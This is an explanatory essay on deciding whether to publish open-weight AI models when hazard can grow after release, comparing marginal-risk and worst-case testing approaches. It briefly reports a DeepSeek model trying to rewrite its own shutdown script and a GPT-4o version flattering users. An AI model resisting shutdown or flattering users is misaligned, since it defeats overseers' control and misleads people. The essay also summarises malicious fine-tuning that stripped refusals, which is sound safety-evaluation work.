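# Deciding on open-weight AI releases when the hazard can grow after publication

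## Why a published model can become more dangerous

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss, in 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has committed to publishing models this way. Once a model is published, nobody can recall the copies. People keep finding better ways to train, prompt and equip the same model, sometimes long after its developer finished testing it, so it can become more dangerous than it was when the developer tested it. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how a release decision should account for this later hazard.

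### From weights to a working system

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The finished model is little more than a very long list of these weights, so it fits in a file that people can copy.

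Training has two parts. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples (radiological images, say), and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one strong model, DeepSeek-V3, on the outputs of another.

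Two more ingredients, scaffolding and computation per task, are added when somebody uses the model. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. Computation per task is the amount of calculation the chips do for a single request. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they can write more steps.

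According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Outsiders can apply both methods to a model they have downloaded. Both are forms of elicitation, the general term for any method, including plain prompting, that gets more capability out of existing weights.

### What a developer gives up

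A company that hosts its model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests, which it can monitor and act on. Anthropic, which hosts the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, and overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. The number of bans shows how far a host's control reaches, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the bans prevented, because accounts can also lose access for breaching commercial terms or being in an unsupported region. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more direct evidence, describing operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks to biological misuse. In each case, its staff stopped the activity and then used what they learned to strengthen the safeguards.

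A company that hosts a model can also withdraw it. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the version released in April 2025 flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to undo that release.

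Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban accounts, or patch or recall the copies people have downloaded. Anyone running a private copy can also leave off the filters that a host places between the model and its users. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails active and 40% without them. Safety results from the hosted service are therefore a poor guide to how the downloaded model will behave.

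DeepSeek drew that conclusion in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company now assesses hosting and weight release separately, and tests every candidate for open release without the server's guardrails. Once the weights are out, DeepSeek will follow press coverage and research about the model and take reports through a contact channel, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). It will learn much less this way than it would from seeing the requests themselves.

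Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but their use can still be reduced. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. An article in Tech Policy Press adds that most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud provider, and that a US ban could apply to both. Such measures would cut off ordinary companies and casual users, but they wouldn't affect copies on private disks, which determined attackers are the most likely to have kept.

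Publishing a model can still be the right choice despite this risk. In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA credited open weights with bringing less well-funded groups into AI research, reducing a few large developers' control of the market, and letting people use a model without sharing their data with anyone. Many users want the freedom to modify a model in private, but that freedom also lets the hazard grow.

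### Elicited capability

What grows is not any property of the file, which stays the same to the last digit. It is the best performance that somebody can get out of the file, given what people know and what they can afford. Call this elicited capability and write it as

C(W, t, B) = max { P(W, m) : m ∈ M(t), cost(m, t) ≤ B }

W is the published weights, t is the date and B is a budget. M(t) is the set of all methods known at date t, cost(m, t) is the price of applying method m at that date, and P(W, m) is the resulting performance on some task. The formula gives the best score that any known method costing no more than B can achieve when applied to the weights. A method may alter the weights by further training, so the weights the user ends up running may differ from W.

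With W fixed, C cannot fall. Take a later date t′. People have not forgotten the methods they knew at t, so M(t) lies inside M(t′). Computation has become cheaper, so whatever fitted the budget before still fits. The later maximum therefore runs over all the old options and perhaps some new ones, and the maximum of a larger set is never smaller:

C(W, t′, B) ≥ C(W, t, B) whenever t′ > t

Both premises have exceptions. Some methods depend on a service that its owner can close, such as a commercial model that supplies training examples, and a chip shortage can raise prices for a while. Over several years, these exceptions look minor. A more serious limit is that the inequality only rules out a decline in C. We need evidence to determine whether C rises a lot, a little or not at all.

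The definition is useful only when the budget B is well below the cost of building a comparable model from scratch. If B is hundreds of millions of dollars, the best method may be to discard W and train a better model, and C would then depend on the buyer's wealth rather than on W.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already accessible behaviour more likely from training that expands the set of behaviours a model can reach. Fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can expand that set, while reinforcement learning under tight constraints may only make accessible behaviour more likely. The distinction is important for a theory of learning, but a release decision has to count both kinds of change, because an attack does the same harm whether the ability behind it was new or latent.

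A developer's own tests give a lower bound on C at the date of testing, because no team can try every method. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harmful tasks before release to estimate the worst case, but its paper on the work, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), acknowledges that larger and more varied training sets might have drawn out more capability. Tests are also limited to the tools available at the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that prepares its models for testing with the "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem". That is a sensible way to estimate C today, but it doesn't account for tools and scaffolding developed later.

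After release, C can rise for three reasons.

**Better methods.** In distillation, a "student" model trains on worked answers from a stronger "teacher" model. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A group of schools could use distillation to turn a general model into a good explainer of fractions, and the teacher might be a model that did not exist when the developer published the student. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an argument for fully open models, observes that an organisation with only the weights can keep a published model and improve it by further training, but that it can't change the original mix of data or the architecture without materials the developer may never have released.

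A published model can produce better results when computation gets cheaper, even if nobody invents anything new. Suppose a county archive uses a model to transcribe handwritten parish registers and can afford one reading per page. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the archive can buy ten readings for the same money, compare them and keep the version on which most agree, which improves the transcriptions. The effect is strongest for models that reason in steps, because extra computation at the time of use often improves their results directly, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes.

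A published model can become more capable when new tools appear that it can connect to. A model asked to plan a rail journey can use only what it learned in training. If the railway later opens its live timetable to software, a few lines of scaffolding let the same model plan around the trains running that day. This can happen even if the railway's engineers have never heard of the model.

In practice the causes mix, but some are easier to track than others. Prices change gradually and publicly. A new method usually appears in a paper or a piece of code, where someone watching the field can find it. Tools are harder to follow because the people who build them may have no interest in AI.

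### Hazard and risk

The examples above are all benign, but the same growth applies to harmful tasks. NTIA warned in 2024 that a wider range of people, including malicious ones, could develop published models into more dangerous systems. The warning is about hazard, which is the harm a model could help capable, hostile people cause. Risk is the expected harm after also accounting for the number of attackers, the defences they face and what they could have used instead of the model.

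The two can move in opposite directions. Imagine a model that helps attackers break into computers with a certain unrepaired flaw, and suppose that it succeeds against 20% of the machines that still have the flaw. Half of all machines do, so an attack on a random machine works 10% of the time. Two years later better elicitation has doubled the success rate to 40%, but owners have repaired most machines and only one in ten remains exposed. An attack now works 4% of the time. The hazard has doubled and the risk per attack has fallen by more than half. (The numbers are invented.)

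In computer security, researchers interviewed for WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* thought that companies using the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws may still have an edge over attackers using open ones. In biology, however, Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that the attacker already has the advantage and that AI may increase it. They also report little concrete evidence on how well society's defences against AI-related harm work. A model that becomes more capable after release does not necessarily become more harmful, but anyone who relies on defences to prevent the harm has to show that they will arrive for the hazard in question. Risk can also rise without any gain in capability if more attackers become interested or a defence is neglected.

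刘 reports that DeepSeek's policy considers a model's inclinations as well as its capabilities, treating a model that can deceive and tends to do so as a different case from one that merely can. This distinction is fair for hosted models but less reassuring for public weights, because a hostile user can train the model to be deceptive. Casper and colleagues observe that even when a model resists thousands of steps of such training, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

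### One approval for every later date

ChinaTechNews reports that under DeepSeek's rules, approval to host a model does not cover releasing its weights. The two approvals should be separate partly because guardrails can be stripped from published weights, and partly because the risk can change over time. Let R(t) be the risk at date t and L the highest risk the developer will accept. A host needs R(t) ≤ L until its next review. If somebody finds a dangerous new method before then, the host can tighten its filters, remove a tool or withdraw the model. A publisher needs R(t) ≤ L for as long as the model makes a difference, and has only the evidence available on the day of release.

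Even a host may be unable to fully reverse its approval of a model, because thieves may steal the weights and competitors can copy part of the model's ability by training on its answers. But a host can work to prevent both, whereas a publisher chooses to give the weights to everyone.

A developer has to make a single release decision on the evidence available that day, and proposals differ on how it should account for hazards that nobody can yet measure. One is to count only the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk its release adds to that of models people can already download. Another is for the developer to train the model for harm itself, find the worst case, and publish only if a safety margin separates the result from a red line, a level of capability or remaining risk that it has promised not to cross. A third approach comes from cryptographers, who have long had to protect secrets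 against attacks not yet invented. They choose a date until which a system must hold and plan to replace it before then. Advocates of staged release would widen access in steps, with public weights as a possible last step, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of this kind that depend on demonstrated safety. The most restrictive approach is to keep the dangerous capability out of public weights, either by filtering the training data or by not publishing the riskiest models. The UK AI Security Institute includes both in its own list of options.

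## The view that a release should be compared with what is already available

On this view, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that can help a novice find flaws in computer networks, and someone else published an equally good one last spring. Anyone who wants that help can already download the earlier model, so withholding the new one would deprive honest users of it and hardly inconvenience an attacker.

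The argument also seems to deal with growth after publication, without anyone having to predict it. Write C_old(t) for the highest elicited capability at date t among the models already downloadable, and C_new(t) for that of the new one on the same budget. If the developer withholds the new model, attackers have C_old(t). If it publishes, they can use whichever is better. The release therefore adds

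Δ(t) = max(C_new(t), C_old(t)) − C_old(t) = max(0, C_new(t) − C_old(t))

If a new training method doubles what both models can do, both terms rise together and Δ stays at zero. The developer only needs to know that elicitation will improve both models equally, not by how much. The comparison already accounts for cost, because a model that is cheaper to run gets more done on the same budget and so counts as more capable.

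The case is stronger if a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. If that release is six months away, withholding this model prevents at most six months of added harm and denies honest users six months of benefits.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. They adapted it from threat modelling, the method that computer-security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

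1. Identify the threat: the misuse, how somebody would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with AI.
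6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as forecasts of how far capability will rise or the cost of running a model will fall.

The authors checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six aren't enough on their own to show that open models add risk, though the authors point out that this doesn't make them wrong. For example, one study found that open language models give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet.

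They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that automatically search software for flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could run the new ones too, with better access to their own systems. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images in Photoshop, but an open image model fine-tuned on one person's photographs lets a non-expert make them easily, and many of these models run on a phone. So an assessor who follows the steps can reach an unfavourable verdict.

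The favourable verdict on software flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In February 2024, the authors also knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source AI tool for testing network defences, running on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are reason enough not to apply the 2024 verdict to the models of 2026, although they don't prove that the attacker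 would have failed without an open model, which is what a marginal assessment has to establish.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model, and covers only risks that someone has already thought of. It can include growth in a known kind of misuse as a forecast at step six, but it cannot account for a kind of misuse that becomes possible only when a new tool appears.

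### What the US government does with the idea

NTIA took a similar approach in its 2024 report. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighed three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the field while keeping the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and asked the government to keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. Officials would collect evidence, evaluate it, and then act, if necessary by limiting access to models. NTIA wanted them to measure, among other things, the lag between a capability's arrival in leading closed models and its arrival in open ones.

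That lag is useful because a dangerous ability in a closed model can warn officials before open models have it. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* expected open models to reach similar performance "within months or years". Organisations that commented on the report disagreed about the length of the lag. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought it was shrinking, because open developers had needed about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

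In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the same cyberattack tests on open and closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was shorter on brief tasks that each need one skill, where the strongest open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

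Officials can use an indicator of this kind to anticipate danger from the next open model. It is less useful for models that people have already downloaded, because the danger there comes from a new method rather than a new release, and officials can no longer restrict those models.

Since 2024 US policy has moved from monitoring open models towards promoting them. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for leading American open models, because startups, academic researchers and organisations with sensitive data depend on them. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners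 get them. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises a compulsory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside even the voluntary scheme. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported this in August, citing three people familiar with the policy. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing US media, reported that open models might still face review later if they achieve a breakthrough in capability. The government had not published the policy's text by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the range of models it covers as still unknown.

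A supporter of the marginal view could defend the exemption by arguing that open models trail closed ones. But the host of a closed model can monitor and ban users, so a weaker model without a host may still give an attacker something new. A review that follows a breakthrough also works only if the breakthrough is a new model, because it comes too late if the breakthrough is a better way of using weights that are already public.

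Congress has focused on competition with China. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, and the House committees' recommendations begin with a chapter headed "Build the American Alternative". Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that there was still no general ban on Chinese open models in October, and that Washington was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans. Industry does not want a general ban. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance argued its case to lawmakers in December, citing lower AI costs across many industries.

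### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Among developers, Thinking Machines, the US company led by Mira Murati, has made the fullest recent use of the marginal view. It published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the company as more interested in letting customers adapt its model than in beating OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. Inkling is still large, with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). It accepts images and audio as well as text, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

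Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the assessment, which also covered a smaller version of the model. The company's own tests had three parts. The first covered weapons of mass destruction and offensive cybersecurity, and measured both the model's knowledge and its ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, including some where the model could use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. On all three, the results were similar to those of other open models.

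Four outside organisations got early access to the model. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for it, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. None found a capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allow. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

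Thinking Machines also fine-tuned variants of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. It then tested these variants on weapons and cybersecurity, where they remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. Models at least as strong in these areas could already be downloaded, and defenders already had to deal with them.

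This is a careful assessment of Inkling as it stood in July 2026. The company went beyond comparing capabilities and considered whether Inkling's extra inputs, accessibility or ease of customisation might make harmful abilities easier to use. However, outsiders may want more evidence to check, because the post gives verdicts without scores and Willison found the model card much shorter than those of other US labs.

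The assessment is weaker evidence about later years. Thinking Machines describes training its variants not to refuse, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at the harmful work itself. Thinking Machines built Inkling for further training, and removing refusals shows what a model can already do but little about how it would respond to months of that training.

### When two equal models grow apart

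Δ stays at zero only if elicitation improves both models equally. Suppose an older model is already downloadable and a developer is considering publishing a newer one. Each completes 30 of 100 tasks today. The older model accepts only text, and its developer has already trained it extensively. The newer one is larger, also accepts images, and has had little post-training. Three things happen over the next two years.

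| Stage | Older model | Newer model | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Better post-training recovers half of each model's unused potential | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| New scaffolding helps users draw on what each model learned in pre-training | 38 | 53 | 15 |
| A new tool supplies photographs of the work | 38 | 63 | 25 |

The numbers are invented, but each gap has a simple cause. Both models completed 30 tasks at release. With the best possible training, the older model could have reached 40 and the newer one 60, so recovering half the difference adds five tasks for the older model and fifteen for the newer one. The newer model is larger and knows more, so the same scaffolding helps it more. The older model cannot process images, so the photographs do not help it. If the red line is at 50 tasks, the newer model crosses it and the older one never does, although they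 were tied on the day of release.

Two models of the same size can have equal scores but improve by different amounts when given more attempts. Suppose one model solves the same 20 tasks out of 100 every time and always fails the rest, while another has a one-in-five chance of solving any task on each attempt. With a single attempt per task, both score about 20. If computation later becomes cheap enough for ten attempts per task, with an automatic check for success, the first model still scores 20. The second fails a task only if all ten attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it scores about 89. A developer could detect this difference before release by giving both models more attempts than attackers can afford today.

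Growth might instead favour the older model, but uncertainty about growth still raises the expected marginal hazard of a release that looks like a tie. Suppose the newer model is equally likely to end up 20 tasks ahead or 20 behind. The release adds 20 tasks in the first case and nothing in the second, because attackers can use the older model. The expected addition is therefore 10 tasks, even though the two models improve equally on average.

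OpenAI's work on gpt-oss gives some reason to expect hazards to grow unevenly after release. Extra training improved the model substantially in biology, mainly by removing refusals and teaching it to use a web browser better. It barely improved the model in cybersecurity, where the model had never refused and browsing seldom helped. If one model's gains differ this much between subjects, the gains of two models with different training histories may well differ too. The researchers could not test this because they lacked the capacity to give every rival model the same extra training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that this led them to underestimate the rivals' worst case. The comparison was therefore cautious for a decision made at the time, since it made gpt-oss look worse than it should have, but it did not show which model could still improve more.

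The marginal view has a partial defence here. C_old covers every downloadable model, and the more models there are, the more likely one of them is to improve as much as the new one. Any gap that opens also lasts only until someone publishes an equally good model. This defence is convincing for a mid-ranking text model in a crowded field, but much less so for a model that is unusually large or the first to accept a new kind of input.

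### Small steps across a red line

A series of releases can cross a red line even if every comparison is accurate. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 40, the red line is at 60, and developers consider an addition of up to 4 points too small to matter. The next five releases score 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little. The ratchet objection is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and the baseline never goes down.

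When each release is compared with what is already available, growth in hazard after publication makes the baseline rise faster. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 48 when it comes out, and users' scaffolding raises that to 54 within a year. A developer whose new model scores 58 compares it with 54 and finds an acceptable addition of 4. Compared with the older model's score at release, the addition would have been 10. No release decision accounted for the 6 points that scaffolding added.

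Releases can also build on each other directly. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

The OpenAI researchers concede the objection. They gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do little once the weights were out. But they also warn that a series of open releases could raise capability to the levels OpenAI classes as high or critical without any clear jump, and they ask developers to consider absolute risk as well.

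In 2026 the baseline for cyberattacks rose quickly. By the summer, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model that AISI had tested. According to The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 then beat it but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee, which relays the report, notes that Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American developer competes with Zhipu, so its claim needs some caution, but the US standards agency NIST also ranked Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open model to date. One of these steps may have been large enough for a marginal test to catch. But a developer that runs such a test now starts from a baseline close to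 the model that Anthropic was unwilling to release generally in April.

Developers could keep each release from raising the baseline for the next by comparing every release with the models available on one fixed date. But a fixed baseline plus a fixed allowance is an absolute limit, which has its own difficulty.

### Limits that only some developers accept

An absolute limit binds only the developers who accept it. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models in September 2026 were Chinese. American restraint alone would therefore leave all of those models available. *Beyond the Binary* found wide differences in safety practice between developers and countries, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish. If a careful developer observes the limit and a careless one does not, the public still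 gets the capability, but from the company that tested it less. Hedlin concludes that the US should make safer open models a national priority.

The argument that a release should be compared with what is already available is close to decisive for a developer whose model only equals a published one, provided the hazards of the two models are likely to grow in similar ways. It is weaker for a developer whose model has a capability that nobody has yet made downloadable. The claim that somebody else will release that capability is a forecast, and it needs a date. If the date is six months away, holding the model back delays the capability's release by six months, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders can do in that time.

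The reply also becomes self-fulfilling when several developers have similarly capable models. Each can point to the others and be right that its own restraint would change little, and together they exceed a limit that each would have preferred to keep. Only a limit that several of them accept can prevent this. Developers can accept some limits even without a treaty. For example, DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 sorts models into tiers and allows open release for only some of them. One developer's limit slows the rise of the baseline only when that developer would otherwise have released the next model to raise it, so such limits make the most difference at the few companies near the front.

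## The view that developers should test the worst case and keep a margin

To judge whether a model is too dangerous to publish, a developer needs a red line and an estimate of how close attackers could bring the model to it. A comparison with other models isn't enough, because it only shows how much risk the release adds. Advocates of worst-case testing want the developer to make the estimate by attacking its own model before release. They think it should publish only if the worst result falls short of the red line by a safety margin, because its testers may have missed something and attackers will have better methods later.

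Developers of open models have often reported only the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* objects that such tests examine the model as released, not what an attacker could turn it into.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger of the two versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement, another area that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level there and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

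In their worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could give an existing model a lot of extra training but couldn't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. The rest used reinforcement learning, on the same system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, to improve the model's skills. The biology training used public and in-house question sets and taught the model to use a web browser better. The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

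The researchers compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Attackers can easily remove safeguards from published weights, so High was in effect a red line for gpt-oss, and the comparison with o3 helped show whether the model stayed below it.

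### What the attack found

One biology test shows that a model's refusals are a poor measure of its capability. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human experts, who got about 20%.

Across the biology tests, the trained model came close to o3 but rarely beat it. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to target this weakness.

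In cybersecurity, the trained model scored below o3 on capture-the-flag challenges. On simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Training the model on worked solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps did not bring it up to o3's level. Repeated attempts helped more, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. They thought a rich attacker might manage that on a private copy of some software, but that anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system would probably be deterred. As computation gets cheaper, more attackers will be able to afford that many tries, but the risk of being noticed will change little.

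These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but wouldn't advance the frontier much.

They also listed ways in which they might have underestimated the worst case. In cybersecurity, their training data covered cryptography well but included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolding was simple, and other teams had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. Because many harmful tasks depend on knowledge more than reasoning, further pre-training, including on documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have improved the model's performance on them more than reinforcement learning did. Outsiders can try all of these improvements after release.

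The cybersecurity result deserves particular caution. The trained model mismanaged time limits, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising approaches. The researchers attributed this to weak general ability as an agent, and since gpt-oss had already had extensive agent training, they weren't surprised that narrow practice added little. This explains the small gain in 2025 well, but it doesn't give much reason to expect small gains later, because better scaffolding and better methods of training agents are meant to fix these faults.

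The study also leaves the size of the margin unclear. If o3 was below High and the trained gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, then gpt-oss was below High too, but we can't tell from this how far below. In biology the margin may have been small. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by July it was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### Which attacker to plan for

The worst case depends on which attacker the developer assumes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of attacker in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

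- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

Publishing the weights exposes the model to all four at once. They can also help each other. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. A test based on the typical user would therefore miss capabilities that user may soon have. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it. OpenAI assumes a similar attacker, but one who could not build such a model from scratch.

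Planning for a rich attacker also gives some protection against growth in the hazard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer tests an attack that costs $5 million and finds the result tolerable. If the price of computation halves every year, a team with $500,000 will be able to afford the same attack after about 3.3 years, because prices have to fall tenfold and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. Until then, cheaper computation alone can't take that team beyond what the developer tested. But attackers who already have $5 million can go beyond the tested attack as soon as prices fall.

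### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek's policy makes worst-case testing a release rule. The company posted a 12-page summary on its website on 3 December 2026. The next day, the Chinese news site Guancha found that the document was gone but gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies as published.

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which 刘 describes as humans no longer being able to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, according to 程, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the model's release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Evaluators don't count the filters on DeepSeek's servers when they assess a model for open release.

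DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that it does this separately for each area of risk, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still land in the top tier for one of them. The tiers are:

- **L1**, below the strongest open model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary assessment.
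- **L2**, level with or above the strongest open model but below the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how the model stands against its red lines, apply safeguards (preferably ones that still work after publication), test without server guardrails, consider a staged release and get the approval of its ethics committee.
- **L3**, level with or above the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally.

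According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee must also approve open releases at L3. It has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and from teams such as security, legal, product and operations, and can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases. That separation should help, but the committee's regular members all still work for the company. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

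The size of the margin is a matter of expert judgement. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full margin analyses. Each model card will summarise the test results and give reasons for the release, which is more than many developers offer. But a reader of the card may be unable to tell a wide margin from a thin one, and without a common scale the committee will struggle to compare this year's margin with last year's. 程 lists quantifying the margin among the problems that the whole industry still has to solve.

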